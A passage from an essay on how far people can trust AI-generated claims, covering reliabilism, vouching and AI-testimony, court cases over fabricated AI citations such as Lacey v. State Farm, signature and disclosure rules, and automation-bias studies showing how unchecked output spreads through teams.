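The third step also does not follow from the first two alone. It requires assuming that the features in the first step are what justify trust in experts, and that only a record or a check could replace them. Critics can dispute either assumption.

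### Is a good record all that experts ever offered?

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They would say that we can rely on a doctor's claims if she is usually right, whether or not she vouches for them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, arguing that a system need not understand the truth or intend to tell it, as long as it reliably tracks it. They would still require such systems to demonstrate competence and make falsifiable claims.

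Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made the same case for computer simulations in 2018. According to Koskinen's summary in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023), they argued that scientists may rely on a simulation whose workings nobody can follow, provided that it consistently gives reliable results. Evidence of its reliability can come from formal testing, the simulation's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

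Koskinen replies that this describes scientists' practice well but leaves out their need to trust each other. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she distinguishes people, who can betray your trust, from things you rely on, which can only disappoint you. Scientists who can't check a colleague's work depend on that colleague not to fake data, cut corners or take risks they would reject. That kind of trust is appropriate only toward someone who can take responsibility, which an AI system can't do.

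For the analyst's purposes, the reliabilists are largely right. Their objection removes vouching from the first step of the argument, but the conclusion still holds because it accepts a record as one of two bases for reliance. The reliabilists can't give her that record, though, and she has never compared the model's market figures with anything. Vouching is most useful when a record is missing. A manager has some reason to rely on an analyst in her first week, because she wants to keep the job, but he has no such reason to rely on a new model.

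### Thermometers and reference books

People readily trust a thermometer, even though it can't be held responsible for its readings. But a thermometer measures only one thing, anyone can test it in ice water, and if it reads two degrees high today, it will probably do so tomorrow. Calculators are similar. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that many people regularly treat calculators as authorities, and argues that legitimate authority comes from sufficiently understanding what a technology does. An AI model produces claims about nearly anything, so its performance on one kind of question is much weaker evidence of how it will do on another.

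Reference books also cover many subjects, but they contain people's testimony. Someone wrote each entry, and an editor usually read it. Thousands of readers then see the same words, so one of them may notice a mistake and write to the publisher. The model wrote the cold-storage memo for one reader, so no earlier reader could have caught a mistake in it.

Koskinen's account of instruments is stricter. She suggests that scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. AI doesn't meet this condition because even the developers can't fully follow how a system reaches its results. In one of her examples, researchers designed a small printed patch that made image-recognition systems report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture, but it was not entirely clear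 why the patch worked so well.

Koskinen may be asking for too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and long experience of its effects was a good enough reason to do so. But nobody can predict where a system will fail without understanding it, so users again have to build a record by testing it on the work they give it.

### Could the developer vouch?

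Perhaps the company that built a model can answer for its output, as engineers can answer for a bridge. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, recommends tracing responsibility back to the people and institutions behind the technology. He cites the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Freiman concedes that it is hard to say exactly who should be held responsible, because so many people contribute to the result.

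A developer can answer for how it trained and tested a model, but no employee has read the model's statement that, say, a country's cold-storage market grew 10% a year. Chatbots also commonly carry a notice that their answers may be wrong, which is close to the opposite of vouching for them.

A company could go further. Suppose the seller of a legal research tool promised to compensate customers for every nonexistent case the tool cited. A lawyer would have a good reason to believe that the cases exist, partly because a sensible seller would have measured the error rate before making the promise. But the promise would cover only the existence of the cases, so the lawyer would still need another reason to think that they support her argument.

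### When the model outperforms the expert

Models now outperform specialists at some tasks, so it may seem perverse to require someone less accurate to check their output. Lange discusses a strong version of this idea, which he calls AI preemptionism. According to this view, when an AI system is a recognized authority on a subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them.

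Deferring to a model is appealing when it is more accurate than the professional using it. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a professional on 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of the questions. If the professional always goes with her own view, she will replace a right answer with a wrong one in about 83% of those disagreements.

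Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered whatever they know, and they have little chance of noticing when it hasn't. He would have them treat AI output as one reason among others, and he names four situations in which to withhold or revisit deference:

- The question falls outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
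- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer, which makes his view closer to preemptionism than it first appears. For the memo, the first condition alone rules out deferring. Nobody has validated the model on that country's cold-storage market, and its results on other work don't entitle the analyst to defer to it here. The last condition would apply to the end of the warehouse subsidy only if she knew about it.

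Deferring to a model on a task can be reasonable when someone has measured its advantage on that task, because the measurement serves as a track record. But the fact that models beat specialists at some things isn't enough to conclude that a particular figure in a model's output is probably right.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Experts do not seem to be the only ones who can answer questions. People can question a model at any hour and get more patient replies than most experts give. Those replies can include reasoning, responses to objections and admissions of mistakes.

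The problem is that the answers, like the reply to "Are you sure?", are more AI output. Koskinen notes a similar problem with separate programs that explain an opaque system's results. Nobody can guarantee that the explanation matches how the system reached those results.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of the statements that models make about their own "minds". She examined two families of open models at many stages of training, along with the text that developers used to train them. The models' stock denial of having a mind was almost absent from the vast body of text used first, but common in a small set of example dialogues used later. She argues that such a statement can be evidence for what it reports only if, roughly, the words are about the state in question and that state helped produce them. The same conditions apply to a model's account of how it found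 a growth figure.

Human experts don't fully understand their own reasoning either, as Koskinen acknowledges. A doctor who recognized a disease at a glance may construct her reasons afterwards. But she can usually remember whether she read the scan, and she takes a risk if she lies about it. A log of what a model did is better evidence than the model's own account. If the log shows that the model opened the report, the analyst knows more than she would from most colleagues' recollections, but she still has to check whether the report contains the figure.

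*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that showing users a model's chain of reasoning encourages them to see the model as humanlike and intellectually superior, and to defer to it. The useful questions are therefore those whose answers users can check outside the conversation, such as "Which page is that on?"

The pattern of an AI's answers to further questions can also support its advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes four levels of behavioral tests for a single recommendation when nobody can yet know the right answer. The tests distinguish advice that lacks support in the user's situation from advice that holds in only some more specific versions of that situation, in all of them, or even beyond it. If the analyst asked whether to build and the advice reversed when she specified frozen food instead of fresh, she would know not to rely on it.

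This adds to records and checks, and the third step of the argument arguably leaves it out. But it mostly helps identify answers not to trust, since stable answers can also be wrong, and finding out how often they are wrong again requires the record.

### Instrument, testifier or authority

Philosophers disagree about how to classify AI as a source. Most accounts of testimony count only people as sources of it, and Freiman groups the reasons into three: machines have no intentions, nobody can assess them as responsible, and they are not proper objects of trust. Calling them instruments doesn't fit well either, because a model produces whole sentences in ordinary language, unlike a thermometer, which gives signs that people read.

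Some cases were hard to classify as testimony even before chatbots. Fricker calls a station's recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveler who learns that they are automatic still has good reason to believe them. Readers also learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, although she was not trying to tell them anything.

Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state or imply a claim, an AI system must generate and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and it must strike the user much as a person's statement would. He adds that the user gains knowledge from the output only if the claim is true. But his definition does not require the system to be reliable, which makes it too loose for anyone deciding whether to pass a figure on. If the model had invented a growth rate of 8.8% and happened to be right, the definition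 as written would count the analyst as having gained knowledge from a lucky guess.

Scholars disagree about whether an AI model can be an authority. Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can, and Lange agrees. On their view, an authority must be better placed to get things right but doesn't need to have beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that even very accurate systems have genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which looks at the knower's abilities and character. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from their colleagues at the University of Zurich, they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that AI has no authority because it can't take responsibility. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*,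 suggest that AI may be a new case of something that can be both an instrument and an expert.

Before sending a memo, an analyst has to ask how well the model does on this kind of question, whether they treat it as an instrument, which needs calibration, or as an authority, which must have proved superior on the subject. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) more practically suggests assessing the whole arrangement around a model as well as what goes on inside it. Documents, checking procedures and an accountable person don't give a model understanding, but they can make the resulting work much more reliable.

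Sparrow et al. warn that AI can also obscure which claims a person has made. Freiman observes that when a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the testimony is the brother's and the phone only delivers it. In the case of the cold-storage memo, by contrast, a person delivered an AI-generated claim, and the manager took it as that person's own.

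## What a sender vouches for

Because the growth figure came from his analyst, the manager used it without opening the trade association's report. Her email barely changed the memo, but it gave him a reason to believe it. In this case it was a bad reason, because she had judged only that the memo looked all right, and no person had formed a judgment about how fast the market was growing.

### Reporting, endorsing and submitting

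The sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out in 1979 that the word "speaker" covers several roles. A press secretary reading out a statement says words that a speechwriter chose to express the president's position. With the cold-storage memo, the model chose the words and the analyst delivered them. The manager has to judge whose position they express solely by how she presents them.

A sender reports AI output if she presents it as the model's answer. She endorses it if she also says that she stands by it. She submits it as her own if she sends it under her name without mentioning the model.

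| Way of sending | Example | What the sender is committed to | A good answer to "Where does the 10% come from?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | "A model puts growth at 10%. I haven't checked." | The model gave that answer to a fair question, and she has kept its caveats | The conversation with the model |
| Endorsing | "A model drafted this, and I stand by the growth figure." | The figure is right, and she has grounds for it | The page in the association's report |
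| Submitting as one's own | "Background on cold storage, as requested." | The memo is right as far as careful work could show, and she did that work | The page, plus an account of what else she looked at |

The analyst's report can be true and still mislead the manager, for example if she asked the AI three times, got 6%, 8% and 10%, and passed on only the 10%.

A sender can vouch for part of a document. She might write, in one sentence, that she has checked the market sizes against the association's report and that the table of competitors is unchecked model output. Her manager then knows what to check if he has only ten minutes.

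When she submits the memo as her own, she vouches for what it leaves out as well as for the truth of its sentences. The memo doesn't mention subsidies, so the manager will assume that she looked into government policy and found nothing that mattered. He probably doesn't care who chose the words, any more than he cares whether she used a spell-checker. Someone reading a job application does care, because the words are supposed to be evidence about the applicant.

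### Where a challenge ends up

In a 1983 paper, Robert Brandom described an assertion as giving other people permission to repeat the claim and making the speaker responsible for justifying it if someone challenges it. A person who repeats the claim can refer a challenge back to whoever told her, which later philosophers, such as Benjamin McMyler, call passing the buck. If the client's finance director asks about the 10%, the manager can say that his analyst researched it, and the question properly goes to her. Large organizations and the physics collaborations that Hardwig described could not work without this arrangement.

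A sender can refer a challenge to someone else only if that person has accepted responsibility for the claim. The analyst can say that she got the figure from a model, but nobody has accepted responsibility for the model's output, so she still has to justify the figure herself. She could refer the question to the trade association, which does answer for its own report. A citation makes this kind of referral in advance, but it fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim. The analyst can't rule out either problem until she opens the report.

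Timothy Williamson holds speakers to a stricter standard, that they should assert only what they know. By that standard the analyst was wrong to submit the memo even if the 10% turns out to be correct. Brandom's account is more lenient, at least at first. The analyst has taken on an obligation to justify the figure if anyone asks, and she may be able to meet it by looking the figure up then. This may be why sending unchecked work often doesn't feel dishonest. But the manager never asked, so she never had to justify the figure, and it went into the client's spreadsheet.

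Someone who can't support a claim when challenged should withdraw it. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who didn't. When a federal court asked her for copies of four cases it couldn't find, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. She then brought to the hearing three other cases with different courts, dates or names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. Ohio's Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026, both for this and for neglecting clients in unrelated matters. In Delaware that August, the federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had himself disclosed the AI errors in a joint brief, but warned him that another incident might end differently.

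### Hard cases

A sender may be unable to judge what she is sending. Jennifer Lackey discussed a version of this problem in 2011. An oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a quick word from a competent colleague who read the scans on the oncologist's day off. The diagnosis is correct, and the oncologist arguably knows that it is. Lackey thinks she still shouldn't just state it, because the patient will expect her to be able to explain it and answer questions. She could properly tell him that her colleague had read the scans and reached this diagnosis. Likewise, if the memo includes a paragraph on refrigerant regulations that the analyst doesn't understand, she can report it as the AI's or find someone who does understand it. She can also confirm that the regulation exists and contains the quoted words, and vouch for only that.

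Knowing that his analyst uses a model for everything doesn't show the manager what she checked, and neither does knowing that she uses a calculator. If he asked her for the model's answer on cold storage, her memo is a report even without a label. If he asked for background research, he expects research, whatever tool she used. A note such as "AI-generated, please verify" turns a submission into a report, but it also leaves the checking to someone who may not have agreed to do it.

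Vouching is harder when the model is more accurate than the sender, because her agreement adds little. If the firm has tested the model, she can honestly offer the test result: "This tool got 285 of 300 such questions right in our trial, and I haven't checked this answer." She is then vouching for the source instead of the claim, much as a doctor passes on a blood count without having counted the cells. A laboratory is responsible for the doctor's count, but somebody at the consulting firm would have to take responsibility for the trial, including whether its questions resembled the memo's and whether the firm had repeated it since last changing models.

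AI agents can also send messages that nobody has read. If an agent writes to the client in the analyst's name to confirm that growth was 10%, she has neither formed a view on the figure nor written the message, but the client can't know that. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In a 2024 British Columbia tribunal case, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

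That decision settles who pays, which is easier than deciding what anyone vouched for. A person who lets an agent use her name arguably vouches for the arrangement, and so invites people to treat its messages as hers. This is reasonable when she is willing and able to honor the agent's mistakes, for example by attending a meeting it booked for the wrong Thursday. But she can't honor a false claim that the market is growing by 10%, because she can't make it true.

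### Signing for a junior colleague

Managers put their names to other people's drafts long before AI, and they are as responsible for a model's draft as for a junior colleague's. In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two English judges held that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same duty to check it as one who relies on a trainee.

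The person signing has different evidence about a model's work than about a junior analyst's. A manager can ask the analyst what she checked. If he catches her dividing four years' growth by four to get an annual rate, she will probably compound it correctly next time, and he will know to check her arithmetic for a while. A model may have no memory of the mistake by the next conversation. Even if it does, it can't lose its job, and the firm may replace it with a different version within months.

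A manager reading an AI-assisted draft still judges it by what he has learned about the junior who sent it. He may know from experience that her numbers are sound when she writes carefully, but that knowledge is of little use if a model did the writing. The same thing can happen between firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers at one firm worked from another firm's outline without knowing that AI had helped produce it. An analyst who only skimmed a memo can honestly say that she checked it, so the manager should ask what she compared the growth figure with.

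### Promises in writing

The analyst's manager had to guess what her email committed her to. Courts can't rely on such guesses, so their rules state what a signature means. The Delaware judge Lori Will called a lawyer's signature on a filing "a certification to the tribunal" in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026).

Under Rule 11(b) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document in federal court, or later argues for it, certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the document's legal claims. The certification extends only to the best of the person's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The signer is therefore vouching for her inquiry, and if she makes a proper one and is still wrong, she has not broken the certification.

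Florida has gone further on legal authorities. Since June 15, 2026, under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* amendments (2026) to its rule on signatures, the signer of a filing represents that she has read it and that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Under the same rule, she vouches that there are good grounds for the document only to the best of her knowledge. The representation about authorities has no such limit, so a signer who searched carefully and was misled has still made a false statement. Even a careful search could turn up an invented case. UNC Law Library recounts that in June 2023 a judge attached one to his opinion as a warning, and both major US legal databases added its full text, with links, before removing it a few days later. Florida's courts may punish a false representation but don't have to, so they can excuse a signer who was misled despite taking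 care.

A column in the NY Daily Record (2026) questioned whether Florida's new sentence needed to be said. The duty should be obvious, and lawyers already had it, but the sentence adds the specific task of looking up the authorities. The older wording let the signer decide what counted as good grounds. The new sentence also replaced a patchwork of local orders that made people disclose their use of AI. The Florida Supreme Court now forbids the state's lower courts from requiring such disclosure.

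A federal magistrate judge in Texas took nearly the opposite approach in an April 2026 order published by FindLaw. He requires a certification and assumes that filings without one were prepared without AI, though he too holds the signer responsible for the content. Florida's approach makes more sense for the reader of a brief, who needs to know whether the cited cases exist more than whether AI helped write it. Disclosure would still help a judge's staff decide which briefs to check first.

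American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is nonbinding advice on the association's model rules, lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts. She need not read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate. She is then making the same kind of promise as the one about 285 questions out of 300. The opinion also tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and supervise the people who use it.

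In one of the two cases decided together in the English *Ayinde* ruling, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with the help of AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The judges thought it extraordinary for a lawyer to depend on his client for the law. By signing, the solicitor had assured the court that a lawyer stood behind the research, though only his client, a layman, had done any. The judges decided against contempt proceedings in both cases but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

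Outside law, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has had a mandatory standard on AI since March 2026. When AI output materially affects a surveyor's service, the surveyor must judge whether it is reliable enough for its purpose and record that judgment in writing, with any concerns. Surveyors may check random samples of high-volume output, such as automated valuations. A written record is more useful to recipients than a signature alone because it gives them something to question. The surveyor must also write it before the work goes out, whereas a lawyer can put off considering what inquiry she made until a judge complains.

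Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. It is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are required, so naming an editor who never reviewed the text would not be enough. But the rule doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and an editor could skim the text the way the analyst skimmed the memo. The rule doesn't cover the memo itself because it is private.

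### The brief that arrived late

Lawyers from outside a state usually work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice there who often files the documents they have drafted. Local counsel may get a brief an hour before it is due and have to sign it or miss the deadline. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief from the previous year that cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that all three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

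A late brief is arguably a reason not to sign. The court relied on local counsel's name as much as on the others, and if judges regularly excuse local counsel for lack of time, lead counsel will have less reason to send briefs early. But he had the least opportunity to prevent the errors, and he did not try to pass the challenge back to the people who wrote the brief. The judge found all three lawyers in breach because all three had vouched for the authorities, then set the fines according to how much each was to blame.

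Other courts have also dealt with lawyers signing a colleague's work. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of legal authority in a motion signed by a local lawyer who had sworn to remain responsible for an outside colleague's filings. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes a lawsuit over a hoverboard in which three lawyers signed motions that one of them had drafted. A second lawyer had no real involvement in the drafting, and local counsel had none.

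### Checking or blame

A signature may lead the signer to check the work, or it may only determine who is punished for errors. Court records contain many examples of the second outcome. UNC Law Library cites a database with 1,058 US cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026, about 40% of them involving lawyers. In roughly 420 cases, then, someone with a professional duty to check didn't do so or did it badly. The total doesn't show how many errors that duty prevented, because it includes only people who were caught, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs were fine.

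More names on a document don't necessarily mean more checking. In a case that Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) describes, an experienced lawyer wrote a motion with ChatGPT and meant to check the citations but never did. His partners didn't read it. An associate read it and made a few changes, but he had not been assigned to check the citations. Local counsel looked it over briefly and relied on the lead lawyer. The court imposed $12,000 in sanctions. In another case, *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research USA* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma wrote that colleagues' filings were "trusted, but never verified".

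Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that someone will check, either. The lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware state court case separate from the federal one, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking them himself. After the other side pointed out made-up quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Will had already written that counsel could not meet the duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November 2026 she fined him $2,500. She saw no point in ordering him to take an AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and led the firm's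 internal training.

His firm escaped a penalty because it had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Normally a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* reports that a judge in North Carolina ordered the leaders of a US attorney's office to explain why the whole office shouldn't be held responsible for one prosecutor's brief. Excusing firms that train their staff gives firms a good reason to offer training, but a weaker reason to check whether staff then look up the cases they cite.

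Some evidence suggests that responsibility can change behavior if it is specific enough. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues told students in advance what they would have to account for. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others, and being accountable for something else did not help. This supports rules like Florida's, which specify what to check. Researchers could test the idea in Florida by looking up every citation in random samples of filings from before and after June 15, 2026, and comparing the error rates, ideally in circuits that had no AI order of their own before that date.

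The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of being caught. In the earlier example, where the sender bore only a tenth of the losses, a $40 check on the growth figure was worth −$34 to her. Suppose she also faces a fine if someone discovers an error she never looked for, and a reasonable check protects her from the fine even if it misses the error, as it would under Rule 11. With a 2% chance of error, the check becomes worthwhile to her once the expected fine for an unchecked error reaches $1,700. A $2,500 fine achieves this only if at least 68% of such errors come to light. If one in ten does, the fine has to be $17,000. (A public reprimand can cost a lawyer far more than the fine, which lowers these thresholds.)

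Mistakes in a court filing are likely to be discovered because the other side is paid to look for them. The defendants in *Leiske* reported the invented quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. The client's finance director has no opponent reading the slide, and the analyst's email carried no certification.

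## How unchecked output spreads through a team

In the cold-storage example, a growth figure passed from a model to an analyst, a manager and a client, and none of them checked it against a source. Offices rarely keep a record of how that happens, but *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit in a federal court in California, produced one. In April 2025, three of the plaintiff's lawyers had to explain under oath what they had done with a set of AI-generated citations and what they had assumed about each other.

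### From outline to brief

State Farm wanted to withhold some internal documents from the plaintiff because it considered them privileged, or legally confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. On April 7, he asked each side for a short brief on whether he should read the disputed documents himself.

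Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. The most senior lawyer on the team, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial that would start on April 14, the day the brief was due. On April 9, he emailed an outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He didn't tell them that he had researched it partly with Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, and they didn't ask whether he had used AI.

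The associate drafted the brief from the outline and added cases he had found in a legal database. He confirmed that his own cases were valid and supported his points, but he didn't look up the ones from the outline. The K&L Gates partner commented on the draft over the weekend without going through the citations. Ellis George then took over the final edits and the filing. The partner later wrote that he "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that this would include a citation check.

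About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked some of them up to learn more. He couldn't find one of the cases or a long quotation that the lawyers had attributed to another case. He emailed the lawyers about both at about 4 p.m., and by about 6 p.m. they had filed a revised brief without those two errors. The revised brief still contained around half a dozen others.

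The lawyers' original brief cited a nonexistent case for the claim that California courts are especially skeptical of insurers who make overbroad claims of privilege. In one of their corrections, they kept that sentence and cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision instead. They seem to have looked for a source to fit the sentence without asking where the sentence had come from.

Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and recheck every citation. He threw out the plaintiff's briefs, denied her request about the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his own fees and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal costs. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and penalized no individual lawyer.

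The table shows the points at which someone could have stopped the errors.

| When | Who had the work | Check that would have helped | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Senior lawyer, Ellis George | Look up the cases, or say that AI had found them | He sent the outline without saying where the citations came from |
| April 9–11 | Associate, K&L Gates | Look up the outline's cases as well as his own | He checked only his own |
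| April 12 | Partner, K&L Gates | Ask who had checked the citations | He commented on the argument |
| April 13–14 | Ellis George, before filing | Look up all 27 citations | The senior lawyer assumed that someone had |
| April 14, after Wilner's email | Both firms | Look up the other 25 citations | They replaced the two that Wilner had named |

The last failure is the hardest to excuse, because the lawyers by then knew that something had gone wrong with the research. Wilner thought it was perhaps the most serious. The K&L Gates partner was confident that the problem was mostly limited to the two citations, but Wilner had looked up only some of the cases, and two bad citations in a small sample strongly suggest that there are more in the rest.

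### The source gets lost

The associate checked the cases he had found himself and trusted the ones a respected colleague had sent. If he had learned from one sentence in the email of April 9 that AI tools had found some of the colleague's cases, he might well have looked those up too.

Once he had put both sets of cases into the draft, nobody else could tell which had been looked up, because all 27 citations in the brief had the same format.

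K&L Gates had a strict policy that blocked its lawyers from any AI tool they hadn't been trained on. Neither of the two lawyers on the brief had access, but AI output still reached them by email. A policy that covers only what staff generate doesn't protect an employer from what they receive, and the Melbourne survey suggests that many senders have at some point not disclosed their use of AI.

### Everyone assumes that someone else has checked

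According to the lawyers' sworn statements, the associate believed that the senior lawyer's firm had checked the outline's citations before sending them, the senior lawyer assumed that whoever drafted the brief would check them, and the K&L Gates partner assumed that whoever filed it would. Each assumption was reasonable, since firms normally check citations at all of those stages. But nobody had clearly assigned the job, and even in his apology the senior lawyer took responsibility "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not".

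Psychologists call the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone "social loafing." In her report to NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

Skitka then tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. She used the same flight simulation as in her comparison of students with and without an automated aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other shared responsibility for watching the map and gauges, and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties.

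In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs did no better than students working alone. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference to either figure.

This result is worse for teamwork than it may seem. If one student misses 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 out of six), only about 10%, or 0.6 events, should get past two students watching independently. With 48 crews of each size, the study would probably have detected an improvement that large.

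The experiment can't show why the second person added so little. Some co-pilots may have left the monitoring to the pilot, and others may have been busy with their multiplication problems. Both people in a pair also saw the same aid, so its silence could have misled them both. Office colleagues have other work too, so the multiplication problems arguably make the comparison with an office fairer. A parallel NASA study found the same kinds of error among professional pilots flying in pairs, but none flew alone, so it couldn't show whether a second pilot helps.

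In Skitka's experiment, telling students they must verify every instruction from the aid made no significant difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" next to each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't help them notice what the aid failed to announce.

How people see their own role may matter more than how many people are involved. In a 1998 simulation study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect on them. But pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. The second finding came from an analysis after the fact, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

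The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that were not there. So a colleague who says she checked a figure may be sincere but wrong.

### Rank, polish and repetition

The associate had once worked at the senior lawyer's firm and wrote that he relied on its high standards. He also trusted the outline out of deference to rank, as it is hard for a junior lawyer to tell a senior one that the cases he cited need to be checked.

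A hospital experiment shows how far such deference can go. In the study, published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, a stranger who called himself a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The difference suggests that people defer less when they know the subject and can easily ask someone else.

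Neither experiment closely matches *Lacey*. The first group of nurses could see a label that contradicted the doctor, whereas nothing in the outline looked wrong. The associate also knew the law and had a legal database open. He needed a reason to doubt the citations, and the sender's seniority made him less likely to think of one.

Readers also take polish as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of quality. In a 2004 study by Justin Kruger and colleagues, people rated a poem more highly when told the poet had spent longer on it. Someone reading a colleague's memo usually doesn't know how long it took and has to guess from how it looks. The K&L Gates partner remembered receiving "what appeared to be a detailed outline" with several case citations. Before AI, finding those cases would have taken hours.

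A document becomes more polished as colleagues edit it, whether or not anyone tests its claims. Several lawyers worked on the *Lacey* brief over a weekend before filing it. Most of its citations came from the associate's own careful research, which probably made the bad ones more convincing.

Repetition can make a claim seem better supported than it is. In 2007, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that when one member of a group repeats an opinion several times, listeners come to think it is widely shared, almost as if several members had each expressed it. In the cold-storage example, the client's finance director might see "10% a year" on the consultants' slide, in their covering email and in his own company's spreadsheet. All three come from one sentence in one memo, so the later documents add no evidence, like the guru's blind follower in Goldman's example.

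The same caution applies to checks. Each of the three lawyers in *Lacey* swore that he had gone through every citation, and their lists of errors are almost word for word the same. The senior lawyer explained that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. Comparing findings was a sensible way to make the list complete, but it means the three lists are not independent confirmations.

### What three readers can catch

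Simple arithmetic shows how much these habits cost. Suppose that 10% of the items in a document are wrong and three people read it in turn, each catching 60% of the errors that reach them. If they work independently, the share of items still wrong at the end is:

0.10 × (1 − 0.60)³ = 0.0064, or 0.64%

If all three readers miss the same errors, the second and third readers add nothing, and 4% of the items remain wrong. If each reader instead expects the others to do the checking, and so checks properly only one time in five, each catches only 12% of the errors, and 6.8% of the items remain wrong. The last column of the table applies these rates to a brief with 27 citations, assuming each citation is equally likely to be wrong.

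| How the three readers work | Errors each one catches | Items still wrong | Chance of at least one error in 27 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 0.64% | 16% |
| With the same blind spot | The same 60% | 4% | 67% |
| Each relying on the others | 12% | 6.8% | 85% |

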